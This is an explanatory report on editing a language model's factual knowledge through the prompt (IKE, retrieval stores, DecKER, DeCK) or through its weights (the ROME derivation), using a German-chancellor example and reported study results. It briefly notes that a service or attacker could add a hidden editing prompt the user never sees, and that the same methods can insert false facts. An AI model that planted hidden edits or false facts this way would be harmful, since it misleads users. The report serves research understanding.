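# Editing what a language model knows through its prompt or through its weights: what each method reveals, and who can check it

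## What it means to edit a model's knowledge

Knowledge editing is a branch of machine learning that studies how to change a language model's answer to a particular factual question while leaving its other answers alone. Models need such edits because they get most of their facts from training text, which stops at some date. Researchers either put the new fact in the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it answers, or change the model's weights, which are the numbers it computes with. In this field, "knowledge" is shorthand for what a model can state correctly, and *parametric knowledge* is the part it can state from its weights alone, without help from the prompt.

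Suppose a model's training text ends in January 2025, when Olaf Scholz was chancellor of Germany. Friedrich Merz took over on May 6, 2025, and was still chancellor on October 14, 2026, when he addressed parliament before a European summit (Hausding, 2026, *Regierungserklärung des Bundeskanzlers zum Europäischen Rat*, Bundestag website). Without an update, the model will keep answering "Olaf Scholz" when asked who the chancellor is, but its operator wants it to answer "Friedrich Merz".

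### How a language model arrives at an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer reads text as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and computes a probability for every possible next token. After "The chancellor of Germany is", our model gives a high probability to "Olaf" and a low one to "Friedrich". The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

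The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in many editing experiments, the list has 4,096 numbers. This vector is the *hidden state* at that token's position. It passes through a stack of blocks (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and each block adds something to it. At "Germany", the vector at first encodes little more than which word it is, but by the middle of the stack it encodes much of what the model can state about the country. The model makes its prediction from the hidden state at the last position, after the last block.

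Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer moves information between positions, so that the position of "is" can draw on those of "chancellor" and "Germany". The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers write FFN, for feed-forward network) works on each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix W and puts every entry of the result through a simple nonlinear function φ. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, write this step as

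h = φ(Wx)

where h is the vector that comes out. In practice a further matrix then brings h back to the size of the hidden state.

The entries of W and of all the other matrices in the model are its *weights*, or parameters. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion of them. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and every question until someone changes them. The vector x, by contrast, depends on the input text. So we can change the layer's output h either by adding text to the input, which changes x, or by editing the weights, which replaces W with W + ΔW.

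### A fact as a triple

Most of the literature breaks a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, written (s, r, o). The chancellor example is (Germany, chancellor, Olaf Scholz). *How to Make LLMs Forget* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines an edit in these terms. A prompt p(s, r), such as "Who is the chancellor of Germany?", names the subject and expresses the relation. If the model has the fact, o is its most probable answer. An edit succeeds if the model returns a new object o′ instead. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) writes an edit as e = (s, r, o → o*), so the example becomes (Germany, chancellor, Olaf Scholz → Friedrich Merz).

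A triple doesn't record when a fact holds or whether it is true. The date matters because Scholz is still the right answer to a question about 2023. As for truth, Ren and colleagues use the example of changing Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to Kenya, and Youssef and colleagues take their edits from CounterFact, a dataset of false statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". False facts are useful in experiments because the model is unlikely to have learned them in training, so the new answer probably comes from the edit. But a method that can correct the chancellor's name can insert a wrong name just as well.

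The definition also considers only the model's output. If the model answers "Merz", the edit has succeeded, whatever happened inside the model. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) examines this gap between output and internal change. Its review of earlier work describes edited facts as often unstable in ways that facts from ordinary training mostly are not: the model fails on related questions, or returns to the old answer under interference.

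### Two families and the cases between them

An *in-context edit* changes a model's answer by adding text to the input, without changing the weights. Youssef and colleagues write this as p_edit(s, r, o′) ⊕ p(s, r), an editing prompt followed by the question, where ⊕ joins two strings. The editing prompt can be a single sentence naming Merz as chancellor, or include worked examples of how to treat new facts. Either way, the input now supports Merz as the answer, while the weights still favor Scholz. Researchers call this a *context-memory conflict*, and the edit works when the model's answer follows the input.

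Companies do this routinely through the *system prompt*, a block of instructions that the operator places before the user's text. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) documents the practice for a model whose reliable knowledge ends in January 2025. In the version dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic tells the model that US government export controls led to the suspension of two newer Claude models that June, and that it has this information "only from this notice". The prompt's note on elections covers the United States but not Germany. For elected officials in general, Anthropic tells the model to give its latest information and warn that things may have changed. A user who asks about the German chancellor with web search turned off should therefore expect the answer "Scholz", with a warning that it may be out of date.

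A *parametric edit*, or weight edit, changes the model's answer by changing its weights. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two main ways to choose the change. Locate-and-edit methods look for the part of the network most closely tied to the fact and compute new values for it. Meta-learning methods train a second network to predict the weight change. Finetuning, which is further training on the new fact, is also a form of weight editing. After a weight edit, nothing needs to be added to the prompt, and every copy of the edited model includes the change. Ren and colleagues also mention that a weight edit adds no computation when the model answers, though they bring up the advantages of weight editing mainly to dispute them.

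Many methods fall between editing the prompt and editing the weights, and papers classify them differently. Hsueh and colleagues classify methods by whether the original weights change, so they group prompts, external databases and add-on modules together as "parameter-preserving". *ManiEdit* (2026) groups add-on modules with stored text as two kinds of memory. For questions about who can read an edit, it is more useful to classify methods by whether the new fact is present as words in the input or as numbers in the computation when the model answers.

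By that test, a *retrieval store* produces in-context edits. The store is a collection of documents, and software fetches passages that seem relevant to a question and pastes them into the prompt. If the software doesn't fetch the right passage, there is no edit. *BlindToChange* (2026) gives an example, again from German politics. Winfried Kretschmann left office as premier of Baden-Württemberg on May 13, 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly when asked whether he still held the post. When it was then asked for current state leaders from green parties to invite to a car industry summit, it searched for Kretschmann's name only together with fuel-engine subsidies. The results that had dates were all news coverage from 2020, and the model proposed him as the sitting premier.

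*Adapters* are small sets of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay unchanged. Hsueh and colleagues describe GRACE, which wraps one layer in a lookup table of stored corrections, and MELO, which keeps many small weight modules in an index and switches on the one that matches the question. Both apply corrections through numbers rather than a sentence in the prompt, so they count here as parametric edits. Unlike a change to W itself, an adapter can be removed by whoever holds it separately. *Cortex* (2026) consolidates text from the context into parametric memory, then evaluates the model without that text in the prompt.

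An *output filter* is a program that screens or constrains what the model writes, for instance by replacing one name with another before the user sees it. It belongs to neither family because the model's own computation still produces Scholz.

### Four tests of an edit

Researchers judge edits mainly by four tests. For the chancellor they look like this:

| Test | Question | Before the edit | Wanted after it |
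|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Who is the chancellor of Germany? | Olaf Scholz | Friedrich Merz |
| Generalization | Who currently holds the office of German chancellor? | Olaf Scholz | Friedrich Merz |
| Locality | Who is the president of Germany? | Frank-Walter Steinmeier | Frank-Walter Steinmeier |
| Portability | Which party does Germany's chancellor belong to? | SPD | CDU |

*Reliability* means that the model gives the new answer to the original question, and *generalization* means that it gives the same answer when the question is reworded. *Locality* means that its answers to unrelated questions don't change, and *portability* means that it works out what follows from the new fact.

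Each score is an average over a set of questions. For reliability, Ren and colleagues take every edited question x with its target answer y, and count how often y is the edited model's most probable answer:

reliability = average of 1{ argmax f_edited(· | x) = y }

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. Generalization applies the same formula to reworded questions, and portability applies it to questions about the edit's consequences. Locality checks whether the edited model gives the same answer as the original model, f_edited(x) = f_original(x), instead of comparing it with a target answer, so repeating the original model's mistake counts as a pass.

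Papers differ in how they compute these scores and what they call them. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls locality "specificity", and its "generality" test covers both rewordings and logical consequences. In *Cortex*, the unedited model scores 40.3% on locality. It would score 100% if its answers were compared with themselves, so the figure is presumably the percentage of correct answers. These differences make scores from different papers hard to compare, even where the column headings match.

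It is also easy to write a locality test that is too weak. Hsueh and colleagues give the example of an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to London. The edited model may answer "London" in unrelated contexts, or raise the probability of "Big Ben" whenever the Louvre comes up, and a fixed list of unrelated questions can miss both. In our case, a good locality test would include a question about the chancellor in 2023.

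Portability came into use with *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) as a harder test than paraphrase. The paper tested edits with other names for the subject ("the Federal Republic"), the relation in reverse ("Which office does Friedrich Merz hold?") and questions that take a single step of reasoning, such as the one about the party. For a language model, the reverse question is a separate test. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced the locate-and-edit method ROME, reports that its edits work in only one direction because the model stores the link from Seattle to the Space Needle separately from the link back, so changing both takes two edits.

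Under the condition set out in the 2023 survey, the party question is fair only if the model already learned in training that Olaf Scholz belongs to the SPD and Friedrich Merz to the CDU. It very likely did, because Merz has led the CDU since January 2022. If the new chancellor had been a complete unknown, a wrong answer about his party would not count against the edit.

Even with a new fact in its prompt, a model is better at repeating the fact than at working out its consequences. *Cortex* includes a reference run on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with 50 facts from a standard question-answering dataset. Unedited, the model scored 2.9% on reliability, 4.3% on generalization and 19.1% on portability, which tests consequences. With the facts in the prompt, it scored 99.7%, 97.7% and 66.9%, so it still got about a third of the consequences wrong.

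### What people can learn from an edit, and what they can check

Here, *interpretability* means learning from an edit how the model holds and uses a fact. ROME began with that aim. Its developers describe it as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge and say they did not intend it as a practical method for large-scale training. Each edit is an experiment in which researchers change one matrix and see which answers change. Researchers dispute whether a successful edit identifies where the fact was stored.

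An in-context edit is readable in a more ordinary sense, because anyone who can see the prompt can read what the operator inserted. But reading the sentence about Merz does not explain how the edit works, including how the weights store the older answer, Scholz, and what happens to that answer while the model produces the new one.

Operators, customers and regulators also need *accountable edits*. The author, content, date and effects of such an edit are on record, someone other than the author can check it, and it can be undone. For the chancellor example, the record would include who made the change and when, the exact text or weight change, and the answers tested before and after. An outsider could compare that record with the running model, and the operator could restore the earlier version.

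Anthropic's dated prompts show the publisher, the wording and the date, but they are not the full set. Anthropic's *System prompts* page explains that for current models the company publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Youssef and colleagues consider a worse situation, in which a service or an attacker adds an editing prompt to the user's question and the user never sees it, even though it is written in plain sentences.

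An in-context edit acts only while its text is in the input, whereas a parametric edit stays in the model file as a pattern among billions of numbers. The rest of this report examines whether the kind of edit that is easiest to read also lasts, and whether anyone can inspect the kind that does. Most of the relevant experiments used open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, so applying their results to larger commercial systems requires a further inference.

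## Editing a fact through the prompt

### From one sentence to an editing prompt

The simplest in-context edit is one sentence placed before the question: "The chancellor of Germany is Friedrich Merz. Who is the chancellor of Germany?" Most models will repeat the name. Getting them to use the sentence only for relevant questions is harder.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, using 2,000 edits from the CounterFact dataset on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After the edit, the model should favor English over French for Darrieux however the question is worded, but still favor French for Montesquieu. With only the new fact in front of the question, GPT-J favored the new answer for 99.7% of the original questions and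 91.0% of the reworded ones. On neighboring questions, like the one about Montesquieu, it favored the correct answer only 37.9% of the time, down from 83.2% before the edit. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model was simply copying the answer from the new fact in the prompt.

Their method, *in-context knowledge editing* (IKE), puts worked examples before the edit. Each example has a new fact, a test prompt and the completion that the model should give. There are three kinds:

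- A *copy* example repeats the new fact word for word, so that the model takes its answer from the stated fact.
- An *update* example rewords the fact and still ends in the new answer. This is for generalization.
- A *retain* example states a new fact, then asks about something else and gives the model's original answer. This is for locality.

With one example of each kind, a complete prompt for the chancellor looks like this:

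```
New Fact: The president of Finland is Alexander Stubb.
Prompt: The president of Finland is Alexander Stubb

New Fact: The president of Finland is Alexander Stubb.
Prompt: Finland's head of state is Alexander Stubb

New Fact: The president of Finland is Alexander Stubb.
Prompt: The capital of Finland is Helsinki

New Fact: The chancellor of Germany is Friedrich Merz.
Prompt: The current head of the German government is
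```

The model continues the last line, ideally with "Friedrich Merz". If the last line were "The president of Germany is", the retain example should steer it to "Frank-Walter Steinmeier" instead.

The published version uses 32 examples, of which 4 are copy, 12 are update and 16 are retain examples (a 1:3:4 ratio). A small encoder model turns the new edit and every record in a training set into vectors, and the software chooses the records whose vectors are most similar to the edit's. Zheng and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. The scores below are the percentage of questions for which GPT-J gave the wanted answer a higher probability than the competing answer.

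| Prompt | Reworded questions | Neighboring questions |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| New fact alone | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| IKE with 32 examples | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| IKE without copy examples | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| IKE without update examples | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| IKE without retain examples | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| IKE with randomly chosen examples | 95.8 | 45.0 |

Copy examples make little difference because the model repeats the new fact without them. Leaving out only the retain examples gives a much worse result than using no examples at all, probably because every remaining example ends in the newly stated answer. So the examples mostly teach the model which questions an edit should not affect. Larger models did this better. With IKE, the 175-billion-parameter model OPT scored 98.8 on reworded questions and 85.1 on neighboring ones. GPT-J and OPT were trained only to continue text, but a current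 chat model can also take the rule as an instruction, so it may need fewer examples.

### Finding the right edit in a store

Thirty-two examples per fact take up a lot of room in the prompt, and an operator may have thousands of facts to correct. Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping the edits in an external memory and inserting only those relevant to a question. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) develops this idea into a method called Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), in which the memory is a list of plain sentences.

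When a question comes in, a retriever turns it into a vector and compares it with the vectors of the stored sentences. It passes the question and the closest matches to the language model, with an instruction to return the fact that best matches what the question is about or to reply "no relevant fact." If the model returns a fact, another prompt presents it as an "Updated Fact" to be used in the answer. Otherwise, the model receives the question alone and answers from its weights.

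SCR includes the middle step because similar wording doesn't guarantee relevance. If the store contains the sentence about Merz and a user asks who the president of Germany is, the retriever will probably return that sentence, since both texts concern Germany and a high office. He et al. found the same problem in their test data, where questions about another property of an edited subject scored high on similarity to the stored edits. For example, one edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, and a test question asks for his mother's name. A similarity threshold can't reliably separate such questions from real matches, so SCR has the language model check each one.

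A later section compares SCR's scores with those of weight editing. SCR's main advantage for anyone checking an edit is that every step produces text. If the answer is still "Scholz" and the operator has kept a log of the steps, the checker can see whether the retriever missed the sentence about Merz, the model rejected it as irrelevant, or the model accepted it but still answered from memory.

### Questions that take several steps

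Some questions depend on an edited fact without mentioning it. For example, to answer "What is the birthplace of the head of government of BMW's home country?", the model has to identify Germany, then its chancellor, then the chancellor's birthplace. The edit changes the chancellor from Scholz to Merz, so the answer should change from Osnabrück to Brilon. A retriever may well miss the stored sentence, because the question contains neither "Germany" nor "chancellor". Several methods therefore break the question into smaller ones and search the store at each step.

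This runs into another problem, which Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, set out to measure. They write the reasoning as a chain of triples,

(s₁, r₁, o₁), (s₂, r₂, o₂), …, (sₙ, rₙ, oₙ), with each sᵢ₊₁ = oᵢ

so that the object of one step is the subject of the next. An edit changes one object and everything that follows from it. The relations (here home country, head of government, birthplace) should stay the same, because the question hasn't changed.

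In practice they don't. Wang and colleagues took 300 multi-step questions and compared the answers of Llama 3.1 8B before and after an edit, using three in-context methods and the weight-editing method MEMIT. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, extracted the list of relations from each answer. For two lists R₁ and R₂ with n and m entries, they computed

similarity(R₁, R₂) = Σ sim(r₁ᵢ, r₂ᵢ) / max(n, m)

where the sum runs over the positions that both lists have, and sim compares two relations by their vectors. Identical lists score 1. No method scored above 0.65, and MEMIT did worst. In a typical failure, the model reached the inserted fact and began trying to resolve the conflict with the older one, and never took the next step. Part of the shortfall may be mere wording, as the score compares phrases written by another model. But methods with more similar lists also gave more correct answers.

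Their remedy, DecKER, has the model plan before it sees any edit. For the BMW question the plan would be:

1. BMW's home country is blank 1 (a country).
2. The head of government of blank 1 is blank 2 (a person).
3. The birthplace of blank 2 is blank 3 (a town).

The software then fills the blanks in order. For each step, it searches the store and checks whether the best match scores high enough and whether it is clearly ahead of the runner-up. If only one check passes, the language model decides whether the edit is relevant. When an edit applies, the software copies the edit's object directly into the blank. Otherwise the model fills the blank from its weights, guided by the type in parentheses. In our example, the model supplies "Germany" and "Brilon", and "Friedrich Merz" comes from the store.

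On 3,000 questions that take two to four steps, Llama 3.1 8B answered 57.8% correctly with DecKER and 36.0% with EditCoT, the best of the earlier methods that edit only the prompt or the written reasoning. A method that follows the fixed links of a knowledge graph came close, with 54.3%, which fits the idea that the improvement comes from keeping the plan steady. DecKER still got more than 40% of the questions wrong, even though a question counted as correct if the model answered any one of three wordings correctly. On another dataset, with Qwen2.5-7B, EditCoT scored higher than the stronger version of DecKER, 74.5% to 70.8%.

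A completed plan also shows which step used an edit, which is useful to an auditor. But here the software settles the conflict between Merz and Scholz, so we learn little from DecKER's success about how a model chooses between them. Researchers study that choice by setting up context-memory conflicts and looking at what happens inside the model.

### Scoring attention heads

An attention layer has several parallel *heads*. Each head computes how much to draw from every earlier position in the text and adds a vector to the hidden state at the current position. If the prompt contains "Merz" but the model would otherwise answer "Scholz", some heads may raise the score of "Merz" by copying it from the prompt, while others raise the score of "Scholz" by using what the model has computed about Germany.

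In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) searched for such heads mainly in Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 24 layers of 16 heads each (384 in total). They paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others. With a few alternative names, this gave 62,992 prompts. In one prompt, they state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. "London" is the in-context answer and "Warsaw" the memorized one.

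Their scoring method relies on the final hidden state being a sum of everything that the layers have added to it. The model has a vector u for every token it can output. The dot product of u with the final hidden state gives the token's *logit*, the raw score that the model then converts into a probability. Since the hidden state is a sum, we can work out each head's share of a logit separately. If head h adds the vector a at the last position, its score is

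score(h) = a · u(London) − a · u(Warsaw)

A positive score means the head favors the answer in the prompt, and a negative score means it favors the memorized one. Yu and colleagues computed these scores on 100 prompts that the model had answered from the prompt and 100 it had answered from memory. They then tested the most consistent heads by multiplying a head's output by a factor α while the model was running. Setting α to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the head's output, and a negative α reverses the head's effect.

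The strongest memory head was 15.7 (head 7 in layer 15). The chosen in-context head was 19.14, though an appendix lists it as 19.12. Setting α to −0.7 for head 15.7 alone flipped 86% of the memorized answers in the tuning sample to the in-context answer. Over all 62,992 prompts, the share of in-context answers rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share of memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%.

Other results in the same paper suggest that head 15.7 is not the switch between memory and prompt. Amplifying the head instead of reversing it raised memorized answers only from 43% to 50%. When Yu and colleagues applied the same settings to CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, in-context answers became rarer instead of more common, and the model gave more answers that were neither memorized nor in-context. They also found from the head's weights that it mostly promotes geographical words. So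 reversing it probably works on capitals because it suppresses place names that the model associates with the country.

### Heads that change sides

Yu and colleagues used one kind of conflict, a single false sentence. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) built ParaConflict, a dataset with six kinds of facts and three kinds of input: no false information, one false sentence, or a coherent passage that supports the false claim. They removed attention heads one at a time, mainly in Google's open model Gemma-2b, and recorded how the probability of each answer changed.

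The four heads tested were those whose removal most raised the probability of the in-context answer when the conflict was a single sentence. When the conflict was a passage, removing two of them lowered that probability instead. For instance, removing head 3 in layer 9 raised it by 0.13 in the single-sentence case and lowered it by 0.17 in the passage case. Both cases used the same kind of false claim and differed only in the amount of supporting text. A label such as "memory head" therefore describes what a head does on a certain kind of prompt.

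Removing more heads can also be less effective than removing fewer. Li and colleagues picked heads whose removal made the memorized answer more likely and removed them in groups, using prompts with a false passage. The probability of the memorized answer was 0.03 with no heads removed, 0.12 without the top head, 0.24 without the top three, and only 0.14 without the top ten. Later heads use the output of earlier ones, so removing an early head can change what a later one does.

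To explain why a single head would serve both purposes, Li and colleagues analyze a very small transformer with two attention layers of one head each. It learns two tasks: recalling a fact about a subject, and copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The same head in the upper layer can do both. In a conflict it attends to the supplied answer with strength C₁ and copies it with strength C₃. It also attends to the subject with strength C₂ and writes the memorized answer with strength C₄. The model gives the memorized answer if

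exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

and the supplied answer otherwise. The exponentials come from the way attention turns its scores into shares. Training on both tasks produces such a head by itself, at least in the simplified version that Li and colleagues solve. Nothing in this small model checks which answer is true or more recent. The conflict arises because the prompt sets off two learned habits at once, and the stronger one wins. A real model has hundreds of heads, and the strengths vary with the input, so the inequality illustrates the mechanism but can't predict whether a particular edit will work.

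### What decides between memory and prompt

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment with capitals on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters and added the other five kinds of facts from ParaConflict. As in the original study by Yu and colleagues, larger models tended to give the memorized answer more often. The original study also found that memorized answers were more common for countries that appear often in the training data. The new study found the same pattern in 17 of the 31 models, but not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Either that model has seen so much text that it has learned even rare countries well, or the word counts used in the new study don't reflect its training data well.

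The wording of the question mattered much more than any of this. After a false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B gave the memorized answer in 0.0% of cases when the prompt continued in a question-and-answer format. It did so in 95.0% of cases when the same statement was followed by "Of course, the capital of Poland is", with the country changed each time. An operator who tests an edit with one phrasing may therefore get a result that a user's different phrasing reverses.

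Other changes to the prompt had these effects:

- Replacing the single sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made in-context answers more common in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points.
- Stating the false fact twice instead of once brought Pythia models of every size to between 85% and 97% in-context answers.
- A paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of in-context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8b, but lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B.
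- The further training that turns a base model into an assistant made memorized answers rarer in Qwen3 by 13 points on average, and more common in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3 by 21 points.

All of these tests used raw text without the chat format that assistants normally receive, so the exact figures may not hold for deployed products. The results still give reason to state the new fact in a short supporting passage and to test it with many phrasings.

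Fouilhé and colleagues also checked what the models knew when the prompt contained no false statement. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors. When one of these models repeats the author named in the prompt, it had no earlier answer to override. An in-context edit is a fair test of the conflict between the prompt and the model's prior knowledge only if the model gave the old answer before the edit.

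Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, use models that read both text and images to explain how a sentence in the prompt suppresses a memorized answer. They gave each model a false statement about a building, a celebrity or an artwork, then referred to the subject either by name or with a picture. Asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorized answer in 2% of cases when the prompt named the building and in 83% when it showed a photograph. The gap varied a lot between models and kinds of fact, and nearly disappeared in the larger Gemma-3-27B.

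Earlier research had found that MLP layers in the first half of the network add remembered facts to the hidden state at the subject's name. Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from the name to the false statement, so that the models processed the name as if the statement weren't there. The models then shifted strongly toward the memorized answer. As a control, they blocked attention in the same way but reset the MLP outputs at the name to their values from the normal run, and most of the shift disappeared. So when the name is in the text, attention to the false statement weakens the MLP layers' recall. With a picture, the model takes more layers to identify the subject, and by then the recall has largely happened.

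In the chancellor example, the sentence about Merz may therefore both supply a name that later heads can copy and weaken the recall of Scholz while the model is still processing the word "Germany". Paraselli and colleagues analyzed the smaller models of three families, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that their findings also hold for a text-only chat model with a long system prompt.

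### Stubborn knowledge

Some facts are hard to edit even when the prompt states the new answer clearly. In *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this *stubborn knowledge* and attribute it to the model having too much confidence in the old answer or too little in the new one.

In one of their cases, the edit failed but came close to succeeding. The prompt states that the official language of France is English, and the question asks for the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country. Before the edit, Llama-2-7B-chat gave "French" a logit of 19.266 and "English" one of 12.211. Afterwards the logits were 17.578 and 17.062. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so "French" went from about 1,160 times as likely as "English" to 1.7 times as likely. Because the software picks the most likely token, the user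 still gets "French".

Across their examples, Bi and colleagues saw the new answer's logit rise sharply while the old one's stayed about the same or fell a little. This doesn't necessarily contradict the suppression that Paraselli and colleagues describe. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and those moved strongly toward the new answer.

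Bi and colleagues use the remaining gap in a method called DeCK. It runs the model on two inputs in parallel, with the edit in one and not in the other, and gives each candidate token v the score

score(v) = log P_edit(v) − γ · log P_plain(v)

where P_edit(v) is the token's probability with the edit in the prompt and P_plain(v) its probability without. The number γ, set to 0.2, controls how heavily the method penalizes what the model would have answered anyway. DeCK first gives a boost to words related to the edit. It also rules out any token less than a hundredth as likely as the top one under the edit, because otherwise the subtraction could promote nonsense.

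We can apply the formula to the French example without the boost. With the edit in the prompt, "English" is behind by 0.516. Without the edit it is behind by 7.055, and a fifth of that is 1.411. Subtracting the penalty puts "English" ahead by 1.411 − 0.516 = 0.895, so the edit now succeeds.

Bi and colleagues tested adding DeCK to IKE on multi-step questions. On a hard subset, DeCK raised accuracy from 14.3% to 45.7% for Llama-3-8B, but only from 15.6% to 19.2% for Mistral-7B. The models were given the right edit in these tests. When the edit first had to be retrieved from a full store, DeCK raised IKE's accuracy with Llama-2-7B only from 20.7% to 22.4% on the standard question set, so retrieval was the bigger obstacle there.

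DeCK is sensitive to the setting of γ. At 0.5, Llama-2-13B scored 48.5% on the standard set, worse than the 63.8% it reached without DeCK. Running two inputs also makes answers about 1.6 times slower. The penalty applies to everything the unedited model would have written, including facts that are still correct. The accuracy scores only count questions that an edit affects, so they wouldn't reveal any damage to other answers. DeCK also needs the probabilities of all candidate tokens at every step, which a model's operator has but a chat user does not.

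### What becomes of the old answer

An in-context edit can almost completely remove an old answer from a model's output without removing it from the weights. Li and colleagues demonstrate this most clearly with a method called JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), which runs the model twice to avoid the problem of attention heads changing each other's behavior. The first run records the outputs of a few selected heads, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs back in. After reading a coherent false passage, Gemma-2b gave the correct memorized answer to 0.2% of the questions. With JuICE, it gave the correct answer to 73.4%, close to the 78.1% it reached with no false text. The added vectors came from the model's own heads working on the same misleading prompt, so the correct answers must have come from the weights.

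Zheng and colleagues found a milder version of this with IKE. They counted an original fact as forgotten if the edit cut its probability by more than half. By that measure, GPT-J forgot 50.5% of the original facts with IKE and 64.1% with a single prefixed sentence. The old probabilities would return once the prompt was removed, so "forgotten" is misleading. Keeping the old fact is partly useful in the chancellor example, because the model still has to answer "Scholz" to questions about 2023. But it can also give that answer to questions about the current chancellor while the sentence about Merz is in the prompt, if the user's phrasing favors what it learned in training.

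We can't learn from an in-context edit where in the network the fact about Scholz is stored. The added sentence changes the input to every layer, so it affects what the MLP layers compute at "Germany", what the attention heads read there, and what they write at the end. The model would answer "Merz" whether the older fact was stored in one early MLP layer or spread across the whole network. Head scores don't show where the fact is stored either, because they identify heads that carry an answer to the output, and another layer may have produced that answer. In the two-layer model of Li and colleagues, the fact is stored in an attention head, but that model has no MLP layers that could store it instead.

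Paraselli and colleagues got their evidence about particular layers by switching off MLP layers and blocking attention, not from the false statement in the prompt. Testing a claim about storage requires intervening in the network itself, as a weight edit does.

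## Editing a fact in the weights

A weight edit for the chancellor example has to make the model answer "Friedrich Merz" when nothing in the prompt mentions him. The hard part is finding which of several billion weights to change, and by how much. Some methods calculate the change from a formula, which requires an assumption about how the network stores facts, while others find it through training.

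### An MLP layer as a memory

Most of the methods below change the second matrix of an MLP layer, the one that brings the result back to the size of the hidden state. From here on, W stands for this second matrix, W_in for the first, and k for the vector between them:

k = φ(W_in x)

v = Wk

In Llama 3 8B, k has 14,336 numbers and v has 4,096, so W has about 59 million entries.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares these two steps to a lookup, with each entry of k as a memory cell. In that account, the entry's size measures how strongly a certain pattern occurs in the text so far, and the matching column of W makes the words that usually follow the pattern more likely.

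ROME, the locate-and-edit method from the first section, treats the whole vector k as one key instead. At the word "Germany", k is the *key vector* for Germany, and the layer returns a *value vector* v that contains some of what the model can state about the country. A single matrix can hold many such pairs. Let the columns of K be all the keys that the layer has learned, and the columns of V their values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* assumes that training has set W to minimize the sum of squared errors between WK and V. Real models may not store facts this way, but the assumption lets us solve for an edit with a few lines of algebra.

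### Solving for one fact

ROME changes W in one layer, which its developers chose using causal tracing, a method the next section examines. For GPT-2 XL, an older open model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, they chose layer 18. The edit has three steps.

To find the key, k, the software runs the model on text that ends in "Germany" and records k at the last token of the name. Earlier words also affect k, so the software averages it over a set of short random openings that the model generated. Leaving out the openings lowered ROME's combined test score from 89.2 to 86.1.

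**The value.** Next, the software looks for a vector v* that would make the model continue "The chancellor of Germany is" with "Friedrich Merz" if the layer returned v* at "Germany". It finds v* by gradient descent, adjusting the vector's numbers in up to 20 steps while the weights stay fixed. A second term in the objective penalizes any change in how the model continues "Germany is a", so that the model still treats Germany as a country.

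**The matrix.** The layer now returns Wk for this key and should return v*. The missing part is r = v* − Wk, so the change to the matrix has to satisfy ΔW k = r. Many matrices do, because this equation leaves the effect on all other keys open. ROME uses the one that disturbs the other keys' outputs least:

minimize ‖ΔW K‖² subject to ΔW k = r

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for minimizing under a constraint, give

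ΔW K Kᵀ = Λ kᵀ

with a column vector Λ that we still have to find. If we write C for KKᵀ and multiply by its inverse from the right, we get ΔW = Λ kᵀ C⁻¹. Multiplying this by k gives r = Λ (kᵀC⁻¹k). The part in parentheses is a single number, so we can divide by it to get Λ, and the result is

ΔW = r kᵀ C⁻¹ / (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

The numerator is a column vector times a row vector, which makes this a *rank-one update* and gives ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) its name.

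The matrix C describes how much the layer's other keys use each direction. Nobody has a list of all those keys, so ROME estimates C from 100,000 keys recorded while the model processed random Wikipedia text. This has to be done only once per layer, and after that an edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

### A toy example, and where side effects come from

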